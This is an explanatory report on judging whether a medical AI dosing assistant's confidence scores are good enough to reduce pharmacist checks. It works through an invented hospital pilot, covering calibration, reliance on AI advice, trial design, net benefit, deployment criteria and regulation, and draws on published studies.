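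ChatGPT-4o agreed with the reference answers in 69.6% of cases and ChatGPT-5 in 65.2%, a difference of one case. Stalp and colleagues also report that ChatGPT-5 outperformed the specialists on precancerous lesions, by 81.8% to 66.4%. But 81.8% is 9 of 11 cases, with an interval of about 52% to 95%, so the result is compatible with no advantage. They ran no statistical tests, call the findings exploratory and ask for a sufficiently powered follow-up. But they also describe ChatGPT-5's higher score as clinically relevant, a claim that 11 cases can't support.

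The researchers started with 30 cases, dropped five as ambiguous, and lost two more because the two guideline authors who set the reference answers disagreed on them. The guideline authors' kappa of 0.88 therefore covers only the 25 clearer cases and would probably be lower on all 30. At the same rate of loss, a follow-up that needed 200 usable cases would have to start with about 260.

The invented hospital can use its own pilot in the same way. If it wants to estimate the calibration slope to within 0.15, because prescribers will read the scores themselves, it needs about 1,420 independent answers. If it expects five questions per patient and a correlation of 0.1, it should plan for about 1,990. Because of refusals and timeouts, it needed 1,050 questions to get 1,000 scored answers, so the total rises to about 2,090 questions. Riley and colleagues allow pilot data to count towards the final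 sample, which would save some work. The hospital should do this only if it has not used those data to choose the threshold or change the assistant.

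## Does showing the score improve people's decisions?

A silent trial can't show how people will use the score, because they don't see it. Even a score that tracks correctness may not improve decisions. Prescribers may ignore it, misread 0.70 as a pass mark, or stop looking closely at answers above 0.90. The last is the biggest risk for the invented hospital. If it drops the full check above 0.90, prescribers become the main safeguard against the 30 wrong answers in that range, and that safeguard would weaken too if seeing a score like 0.96 makes them less careful.

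Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to a language model while they worked through written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. In The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI*, Autor and Manyika (2025) describe radiologists who did nearly the opposite of what a confidence score is meant to encourage: they often overrode an AI tool's confident predictions, and often replaced their own better judgements with its uncertain ones.

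### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting AI advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is incorrect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Asking people how much they trust a system does not measure either of these errors.

Counting how often people agree with the system doesn't show whether they make good decisions either. Suppose the invented assistant is right on 80 of 100 answers. A prescriber who accepts exactly those 80 has the same agreement rate as one who accepts 80 answers at random, which would on average include 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

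Researchers can learn more by recording a person's decision before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the informative cases into four outcomes.

| First decision | Advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

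Each row gives one measure, with formulas that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses:

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance}+\text{over-reliance}}$$

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance}+\text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

Suppose the invented hospital's prescribers start with a wrong dose in 40 cases where the assistant is right, and switch to the right dose in 30 of them, so relative AI reliance is 0.75. In another 20 cases they start with the right dose and the assistant is wrong. They keep the right dose in 12 of these, so relative self-reliance is 0.60. With a more persuasive display, they might switch in 36 of the 40 cases but keep the right dose in only 8 of the 20. Correct final decisions would rise from 42 to 44, while relative self-reliance would fall to 0.40. A hospital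 that measured only accuracy would not see that its prescribers had become more likely to give up a right dose for wrong advice.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a multi-step procedure of this kind. The procedure makes people think before they see the advice, but on a busy ward they may not. The hospital can instead show the advice from the start and count how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones. It then needs a comparison without AI, since some people would have chosen the same wrong dose unaided.

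### A trial with three conditions

The hospital needs decisions made without AI, with the assistant's answer alone, and with the answer and its score. If it left out the middle condition, it would credit the score with any benefit that came from the answer. With 60 cases and three randomly assigned groups of staff, it could rotate the conditions like this:

| Invented trial | Cases 1–20 | Cases 21–40 | Cases 41–60 |
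|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No AI | Answer | Answer and score |
| Group B | Answer | Answer and score | No AI |
| Group C | Answer and score | No AI | Answer |

Different staff decide each case in each of the three ways, so no one sees a case twice. Each person should see the three sets in random order, and the cases within each set should also be in random order. The outcomes to record are the accuracy of the final dose, the share of wrong answers accepted, the share of right answers rejected, and the time per case. Time matters because the hospital mainly wants to save pharmacists' work. It could reasonably adopt a display that made checking much faster without changing accuracy, depending on how much weight each has in the net benefit calculation.

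The rotation prevents the simplest kind of carry-over, in which one condition affects what people do in the next. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on the same day, first without a model's help and then with it, so any improvement could come partly from a second look at the case.

Even with the rotation, seeing scores in one set can affect decisions in the next. Someone who has just seen several low scores attached to wrong answers may distrust the assistant in the next set, where no scores appear. Because the order is random, the hospital can check for this by comparing only each person's first set. It could also keep each person in one condition throughout, but it would then need more people, because differences in skill between the groups would make the effect of the scores harder to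 detect.

The trial also needs cases in which the assistant is confident and wrong. Only 30 of the 1,000 invented answers are like this, so a random sample of 60 would contain about two. The hospital should include more of them and adjust the results for the oversampling. For example, the trial could use equal numbers of high-scoring and low-scoring errors.

| Wrong answers accepted in the invented trial | Answer alone | Answer and score |
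|---|---|---|
| Scoring 0.90 or higher | 30% | 60% |
| Scoring below 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| Average in the trial | 30% | 35% |
| Average with the ward's mix of errors (30 high, 170 low) | 30% | 17.5% |

On the wards, the score would cut accepted errors from 60 to 35 out of 200, even though it looks harmful in the trial. It would also double accepted errors above the threshold, from 9 to 18, so the hospital should report both groups. Weighting can't correct for the possibility that a trial full of errors makes people more suspicious than they would be at work.

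### An experiment with 272 participants

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, ran an experiment close to this design, though each participant saw only one condition. They recruited 272 US adults online and showed them short tables of facts about a person, such as age, education and hours worked. Participants judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, they judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI's suggestion was correct on 32 of the 40. Its confidence was misleadingly high on four of the eight errors and suitably low on the other four.

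| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion, and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and confidence score | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy, and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. The gains were small, at 4.5 and 3.5 percentage points, or between one and two more correct answers in 40 cases. Anyone who accepted every AI suggestion would have scored 80%. Behzad and colleagues recruited the group without AI separately, so assignment to it was not random.

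For a hospital that already has an assistant, the better comparison is with people who saw only the suggestion. By a rough calculation from the published figures, showing the confidence score added 3.5 points (95% interval about 0 to 7), and showing accuracy on similar people added 2.5 points (about −1 to 6). This is weak evidence that either display helped more than the suggestion alone.

Acceptance rates are more informative. The table shows the odds that participants accepted a suggestion, relative to the odds for those who saw only the suggestion, so a value of 2 means twice the odds.

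| AI suggestion | Confidence score shown | Accuracy on similar people shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Wrong, with low confidence | 0.61 | 0.55 |

Both displays helped people accept correct suggestions and reject the errors that came with a warning. They also made people more likely to accept confident errors, the kind the fictional hospital fears most.

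*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to doctors. It concludes that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions at all, but that showing performance on similar past cases did. In the experiment, stating the accuracy produced no clear gain, but the interval runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 5, which does not rule out an improvement. Showing the plain confidence score also worked at least as well as showing performance on similar cases.

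In the original data, information about similar cases made people more likely to accept the AI's confident errors than the suggestion alone did. The effect was smaller than with the confidence score, but this difference was not statistically significant. Gurney and colleagues nevertheless describe the information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

### What people infer without a score

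If the hospital hides the score, prescribers will still form an impression of how reliable each answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such impressions with the models' confidence. The 301 participants read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The models' token-based confidence had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates, based on the models' ordinary explanations, had AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.60.

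Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Other participants read explanations that opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the responses where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For those responses, people's estimates better separated right answers from wrong ones and were closer to the models' actual accuracy.

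However, their final answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A warning could help a pharmacist much more, because a pharmacist who doubts a dose can look it up, but it would do little for a night-shift prescriber who has no time to do so.

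### Clinicians given wrong advice

Expertise does not reliably protect people from bad advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
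|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists saw no score that might have warned them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a warning in a randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. As in the income experiment, the treatment group saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark. They also saw a rating of each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour, that averaged the judgements of three other language models. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the treatment group's diagnostic reasoning 7.6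 percentage points higher than the control group's (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most direct evidence here that showing professionals a score can help them. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so either could be responsible. The main result also averages over right and wrong recommendations, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from rejecting errors and how much from using good advice. Qazi and colleagues took their ratings from other models, so the result may not apply to an assistant's confidence in its own answers.

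### Do explanations help people spot errors?

A hospital might hope that prescribers will catch confident errors by reading the assistant's reasoning. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability: how well an explanation enables a reader to judge whether the answer is correct. To measure it, they first have raters judge each answer without its explanation. This creates four groups: wrong answers that the raters accepted (FP) or rejected (TN), and right answers that they rejected (FN) or accepted (TP). They then calculate the share of correct verdicts in each group when raters see the explanation, and average the four:

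$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac14\left(v_{\text{FP}}+v_{\text{TN}}+v_{\text{FN}}+v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

A rater who accepts everything scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.5, even if the model is right 90% of the time.

In a small test, 19 university students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw an explanation. With about 150 judgements of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped.

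Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for their larger comparisons. More accurate models tended to have less verifiable explanations, mostly because their wrong answers came with more convincing reasoning. Rewording the least confident explanations to sound unsure typically raised the measure by less than 0.02. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the confidence measures they used were poor at identifying the wrong answers. This may explain why they saw little gain when Steyvers and colleagues found a benefit from matched wording, since wording can't give readers more information than the confidence score contains.

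Giving people outside information worked better. When a stronger model checked each factual claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, the measure rose by 0.03 to 0.09. The equivalent for a dosing assistant would be to show the relevant formulary entry beside the answer.

Results from doctors are mixed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors.

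Their figures on wrong advice only partly support that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time without it. When shown a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice far more often, 63% to 80% of the time. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% against 75%), so the radiologists who saw the reasoning got better advice. In cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

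In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians often failed to improve, or did worse, after seeing a biased response from a model. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect, though the estimates are very imprecise.

### From volunteers to pharmacists

Most of this research involves people unlike the hospital's staff. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices and two tested people with expertise in the field or in AI. Novices may gain less from a warning because they have no better answer of their own, but they may gain more from the AI's answer because they know less to begin with. The size of an effect among online volunteers is therefore a poor predictor of its size among pharmacists, which could be larger or smaller.

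Artificial tasks also differ from ward work in feedback and error rates. Participants in the income experiment learned the right answer after every case, so they could discover when the confidence score was misleading. A prescriber may never hear that a dose was slightly wrong. Errors were also more common in the experiments. They affected 20% of suggestions in the income task, 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and half of the recommendations in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, compared with 5% above the invented hospital's threshold.

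At that rate, ten high-scoring answers in a row would all be correct about 60% of the time. Ward staff would therefore often see by chance the run of good advice that Dratsch and colleagues arranged on purpose. The hospital's own trial should use its pharmacists and prescribers, give them only their usual amount of time, withhold feedback, and show them a long run of correct high-scoring answers before the first confident error.

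## What results should permit, delay or stop deployment?

After its pilot, the invented hospital has to decide whether pharmacists can stop fully checking answers that score 0.90 or higher. It needs to know how many wrong doses would go unchecked and whether that many is acceptable. It can't determine either from the invented assistant's ECE of 0.056 and AUROC of 0.78, even though both would pass a simple rule that a vendor might offer, such as an ECE below 0.10 and an AUROC above 0.75.

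### Why no ECE or AUROC cut-off is enough

Two assistants can have the same ECE but very different error rates among unchecked answers. Suppose a second assistant also has a mean confidence of 0.96 on 600 answers and 0.70 on 400 others.

| Invented assistants | Wrong at or above 0.90 | Wrong below 0.90 | Overall accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's | 30 of 600 (5%) | 170 of 400 | 80% | 0.056 |
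| The rival | 80 of 600 (13%) | 120 of 400 | 80% | 0.056 |

The rival is perfectly calibrated below the threshold and overconfident above it, where overconfidence does the most harm. Expected calibration error (ECE) adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy without regard to where they occur.

A model can pass an ECE cut-off and still be poorly calibrated. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* reports ECEs of 0.068 to 0.118 for four models, with overlapping intervals. Their calibration slopes, which should be 1, ranged from 0.65 to 2.69. A cut-off of 0.10 would have passed the model with a slope of 0.65, whose predictions were much too extreme.

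AUROC has a different weakness, because it does not depend on how many answers are wrong. Suppose the invented hospital used its assistant on a ward with harder questions, where 40% of answers were wrong instead of 20%. If the same shares of correct and incorrect answers still scored above 0.90, AUROC would stay at 0.78, but the error rate among answers scoring above 0.90 would rise from 5% to 12%.

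A model with a higher AUROC can lead to worse decisions. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two models that predict heart disease and stroke, using data from two million UK patients. The model with the higher AUROC (0.776, compared with 0.771) overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other would have selected 110.

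*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends working backward from the outcome a medical AI system should improve. The invented hospital would therefore start with the checks it wants to drop.

### Four limits to set in advance

The hospital should set its limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team that hoped for a 5% error rate and found 7% could easily persuade itself that 7% was fine.

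It first needs a limit on the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose it chooses 5%. The pilot found 30 errors in 600 answers, which is exactly 5%, but another 600 answers would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval, which works well when errors are rare, shows the range of true rates that are compatible with the result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

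With $\hat p=0.05$, $n=600$ and $z=1.96$, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 7.0%. The observed rate meets the 5% limit, but the upper end of the interval does not. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance which of the two must meet the limit.

If the upper end of the confidence interval for the error rate must be 5% or lower, the assistant can make at most 19 errors in 600 answers. An assistant with a true error rate of 5% would pass this test only about 2% of the time. An assistant with a true rate of 3% would still fail about 35% of the time, but a larger sample would reduce that risk.

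The second limit concerns severity. Suppose 24 of the 30 errors are minor, 5 are moderate and 1 is severe. One severe error in 600 answers gives an interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.9%, so the assistant would meet a limit of 1% but not one of 0.5%.

The third limit is the worst result the hospital would accept for any group of patients. In the earlier example of 500 accepted answers about adults and 100 about children, the error rate was 3% for adults (interval 1.8% to 4.9%) and 15% for children (9% to 23%). Even the upper end of the interval for adults is within the 5% limit.

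The hospital should name these groups in its protocol, because if enough groups are checked, some will look good or bad by chance. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* compares groups by race, gender, hospital, hospital type and insurance, and uses a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons.

Finally, the hospital needs to know how many answers its pharmacists can check. Of the 1,050 questions in the invented pilot, 400 got answers below the threshold and 50 got no scored answer, so pharmacists would have to handle 43% of the questions. A higher threshold would let through fewer errors but add to the pharmacists' work.

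### Weighing missed errors against needless checks

These limits still leave open why 5% should be acceptable and not 2% or 10%. Net benefit answers this by putting errors and checks on one scale:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{errors caught}}{N}-\frac{\text{needless checks}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

$N$ is the number of answers, a needless check is a full check of a correct answer, and $t$ is the error probability at which a check becomes worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains $t$ with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a $t$ of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. This doctor therefore considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

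The hospital can ask its pharmacists how many answers they are willing to check to find one error. If a full check takes three minutes, a $t$ of 0.05 means spending up to an hour to find one.

| $t$ | Needless checks worth one missed error | Net benefit, checking below 0.90 | Net benefit, checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 0.165 | 0.184 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
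| 0.20 | 4 | 0.113 | 0 |

Checking only the invented assistant's answers below the threshold catches 170 errors and takes 230 needless checks. At a $t$ of 0.10, the net benefit is 0.170 − 0.230/9 = 0.144. Checking every answer catches all 200 errors but takes 800 needless checks, so its net benefit is 0.200 − 0.800/9 = 0.111. The net benefit of checking nothing is 0 at any $t$.

The two policies differ only in the 600 answers above the threshold. Checking these would catch 30 more errors but add 570 needless checks, or 19 for each error caught. The policies are equally good when $t$ is 0.05, because one missed error is then as bad as 19 needless checks. In general, the hospital should leave a group of answers unchecked only if their error rate is below $t$, so $t$ is also the tolerable error rate.

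Vickers and colleagues also express net benefit as the number of interventions avoided. At a $t$ of 0.10, one missed error counts as much as nine needless checks. Per 1,000 answers, the plan saves 570 needless checks but misses 30 errors, which count as 270 checks. It is therefore as good as a plan that avoids 300 needless checks and misses no errors.

A policy has to beat both checking everything and checking nothing. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* uses the same test for opioid misuse screening. People will disagree about $t$, so the hospital should calculate net benefit over a range of values it chose beforehand. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* uses 0.05 to 0.30 for referring samples to an expert, which makes a missed cancer about 19 times as bad as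 a needless referral at 0.05 and about 2.3 times as bad at 0.30.

Using a single $t$ gives all errors the same weight, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the hospital would accept 5 needless checks to catch a minor error, 30 for a moderate one and 500 for a severe one. The 30 errors above the threshold are worth 24 × 5 + 5 × 30 + 1 × 500 = 770 checks. Finding them would take only 570 needless checks, so the hospital should check everything. But one severe error accounts for 500 of the 770, and the pilot results are compatible with a true average of about 0.2 to 6 severe errors per 600 answers. The hospital should therefore be cautious about any net benefit figure that depends on severe errors.

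### Four levels of calibration

Net benefit also shows how good calibration needs to be. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Requirement | Invented assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean confidence equals overall accuracy | 85.6% against 80% |
| Weak | The calibration intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 | Intercept −0.47, slope 1.13 |
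| Moderate | At each level of confidence, the share of correct answers equals the confidence | 95% correct at 0.96, but 57.5% at 0.70 |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of the model's inputs | At 0.96, 97% correct for adults but 85% for children |

The calibration intercept is the shift in log-odds that would make mean confidence match accuracy, with the slope held at 1. It is negative here, so the assistant is overconfident on average.

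Strong calibration is out of reach. Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian even for medical models with a handful of inputs, and a language model's input can be any text. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration and prove that it prevents a certain kind of harm. If a share $r$ of the answers in a group are wrong, each check adds on average

$$r-(1-r)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{r-t}{1-t}$$

to the total net benefit before dividing by $N$. This is positive when $r$ is above $t$ and negative when it is below. With moderate calibration, the stated error probability equals $r$, so a hospital that checks only when this probability is above $t$ makes every worthwhile check and no others. On average, it can't do worse than by checking everything or nothing.

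The invented assistant isn't moderately calibrated, but this may not matter. Its stated error probabilities are 4% above the threshold and 30% below it, while the true rates are 5% and 42.5%. A hospital that relied on the stated figures would make the wrong choice only if its $t$ was between 4% and 5% or between 30% and 42.5%. At a $t$ of 10%, the stated and true figures lead to the same checks, so the 12.5-point gap that causes most of the assistant's ECE has no effect on the plan.

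The number of errors limits how much of this a pilot can test. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 100 events and 100 non-events for the intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a curve that shows moderate calibration. A pilot with 100 answers and 20 errors can therefore test only mean calibration, while the invented pilot's 200 errors just meet the minimum for a curve.

### A filter that left half the questions unanswered

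An impressive average can still be inadequate for making a decision, as a study of radiology questions shows. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked two older OpenAI models 706 questions about medical images. Each model answered every question 15 times, and the researchers discarded questions whose answers had a semantic entropy above 0.3, about a quarter of the maximum.

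| Model | Accuracy on all 706 questions | Accuracy after filtering | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 76.3% | 372 (53%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 68.3% | 207 (29%) |

The paper's abstract gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 after filtering, but the paper's results for the two sets of questions combine to 68.3%, which also matches the reported gain of 13.5 points.

For GPT-4o, the filter removed 262 of the 341 wrong answers, along with 110 right ones. But 79 (24%) of the 334 remaining answers were wrong. By the net benefit calculation, a hospital should leave these answers unchecked only if it thinks a missed error is no worse than about three needless checks, and few hospitals would think that about a diagnosis.

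The gain also came largely from keeping easier questions. The filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about the type of scan, which GPT-4o mostly got right, but only 11 of the 125 about abnormalities. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this change in mix would have raised accuracy from 52% to about 69% even if the filter had not separated right from wrong answers within each type of question. Refusing every question about abnormalities would have raised accuracy to about 60%, a third of the filter's gain, while leaving only 18% of the questions unanswered.

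The abnormality questions matter most for diagnosis. After filtering, GPT-4o had 11 of these questions left and answered 4 correctly. GPT-4.1 had 31 left and answered 3 correctly, a slightly lower share than before filtering, so its consistent answers to these questions were usually wrong. A hospital that set a separate limit for each type of question would have seen the problem at once. Wienholt and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and say that radiologists should still verify the answers in safety-critical use.

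### Go, amend or stop

Pilot trials often use a traffic-light system, in which green means go ahead to the main trial, amber means change something first, and red means stop. Under the reporting guidelines by Eldridge and colleagues, described earlier, researchers should report any criteria they set in advance for deciding whether and how to proceed. The amber zone is useful because, with a single pass mark, the hospital would have to treat 19 errors as a success and 20 as a failure, although the two results provide almost the same evidence.

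The invented hospital could adopt these rules for answers at or above 0.90 and for its pharmacists' workload.

| Invented criterion | Go | Amend | Stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 600 accepted answers | 19 or fewer | 20 to 40 | 41 or more | 30: amend |
| Severe errors in 600 accepted answers | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 or more | 1: go |
| Error rate in the worst patient group | Interval entirely below 10% | Interval includes 10% | Interval entirely above 10% | 9% to 23%: amend |
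| Questions that pharmacists must handle | 45% or fewer | 46% to 60% | More than 60% | 43%: go |

The rules require different strengths of evidence. With 41 errors or more, the whole interval for the error rate is above 5%, so the hospital can be fairly sure that the plan fails. The hospital stops at four severe errors without waiting for proof that their rate is above 1%, because patients could die in the meantime. For workload, it uses the observed figure alone, since a wrong estimate would only waste some time.

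The deployment decision depends on the worst result, so the hypothetical hospital should amend its plan. It could restrict the plan to adults, but if it chose adults because their results were good in this pilot, it would need new cases to confirm those results. It would also need new cases if it raised the threshold. If the assistant keeps giving the same wrong doses, an automatic check against the formulary would probably help more than either change.

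Collecting more answers without changing anything is a poor amendment here. If the true error rate is 5%, more data will narrow the interval around 5%, and its upper end will almost always stay above the limit. But if the true rate is 3%, about 1,040 accepted answers would give a 90% chance of passing. The hospital should set that sample size before it starts.

Even four green results would permit only the next stage, such as a full validation study or limited use with random checks. The hospital would also need evidence on whether showing the score makes prescribers less careful.

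### What regulators ask for

Regulators also base the evidence they want on the decision it will support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out seven steps in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), its draft guidance on AI evidence about drug safety, effectiveness and quality. The steps are to define the question, define how people will use the model, assess the risk, plan the tests, carry them out, document the results, and decide whether the model is adequate. The guidance doesn't cover hospital dosing tools, but its reasoning applies well to them.

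In the draft, risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect, and the draft rates this as high risk. In another, a model checks how full vials are, but the risk is medium because the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, so the decision relies less on the model. By the same logic, the invented hospital would lower the risk of its plan by having pharmacists check a random sample of the accepted answers.

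The draft recommends stricter acceptance criteria for riskier models and confidence intervals for every performance estimate, but gives no universal minimum. If the evidence falls short, it offers five options:

- rely on other evidence alongside the model
- test more rigorously or add development data
- introduce controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject or revise the intended use

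The first four are ways to amend a plan, and the last can mean amending or stopping.

The FDA has not settled its approach to medical devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper, which is explicitly not guidance, considers testing a device first on benchmarks and then under real or realistic clinical conditions (summarised in Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The second stage could range from a test on stored patient data, through a silent trial, to a prospective study.

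Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Their instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no minimum level and does not mention calibration, so a supplier could comply without publishing the error rate the hypothetical hospital needs for outputs with confidence above 0.90.

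### Strict limits and the cost of delay

The case for strict limits is that adopting a bad plan is worse than delaying a good one. At the invented hospital, a delay takes up pharmacists' time, but a bad plan may lead to patients getting wrong doses that nobody catches. Dropping the checks also removes much of the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

The acting head of FDA's drug centre went further, saying that an expert must review any AI output in drug manufacturing before a company acts on it, according to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026). Under such a rule, no pilot result could justify skipping a check. The article raises the question of whether companies could review less as a tool proves more reliable, which is what the invented hospital hopes to do. The manufacturing rule may not be a good model for hospitals,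 since one wrong specification can spoil every batch of a drug, while a wrong dose usually affects one patient.

Delaying deployment can also harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber is a business lobby whose members sell such tools, but the point doesn't depend on who makes it. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

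The invented hospital can estimate how many errors a delay would let through. Checking 600 high-scoring answers at three minutes each takes 30 hours and catches 30 errors. If pharmacists could catch two equally serious errors an hour by reviewing discharge prescriptions instead, they would catch 60 in the same time. Delay would then let more errors through than the plan, provided the pharmacists spent those hours on the prescriptions.

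Vickers and colleagues raise a more basic objection to strict limits. In classical decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. A person rushing home should take the bus route that has been faster on average, even if the difference could be due to chance. By this argument, the decision shouldn't depend on the upper end of the interval.

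The argument works best when a wrong choice does little harm and is easy to notice. Someone who takes the slower bus notices the mistake the same evening, but a hospital that has stopped checking answers may not notice its mistake for months. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed, which is a large part of a pilot's purpose.

The two approaches can conflict only when $t$ falls inside the interval for the error rate. For the invented assistant, that interval is 3.5% to 7.0%, so they can conflict at a $t$ of 5%. At a $t$ of 10%, the whole interval is below the limit, and both approaches favour dropping the checks if all errors count alike. At a $t$ of 2%, the whole interval is above the limit, and both favour keeping them. The hospital's choice of $t$ therefore matters more than its choice of statistical rule, and pharmacists, doctors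 and patients should discuss the choice of $t$ before the pilot begins.

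## When does a pilot result stop applying?

Suppose the invented hospital's plan passes every test, and pharmacists stop fully checking answers that score 0.90 or higher. The evidence covers only one version of the assistant and the questions that prescribers asked during the study. Wards, staff, software and formularies change. A prescriber who sees a score of 0.96 can't tell whether 5% or 12% of such answers are now wrong.

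### Harder questions

Suppose the invented hospital opens a kidney unit, and the assistant's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, as in the earlier example of a harder ward. The score still flags 85% of errors and passes 71.25% of correct answers.

| Invented assistant, per 1,000 answers | Pilot | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, at or above 0.90 | 570 | 427.5 |
| Wrong, at or above 0.90 | 30 | 60 |
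| Error rate at or above 0.90 | 5% | 12.3% |
| Share of answers at or above 0.90 | 60% | 49% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| ECE | 0.056 | 0.227 |

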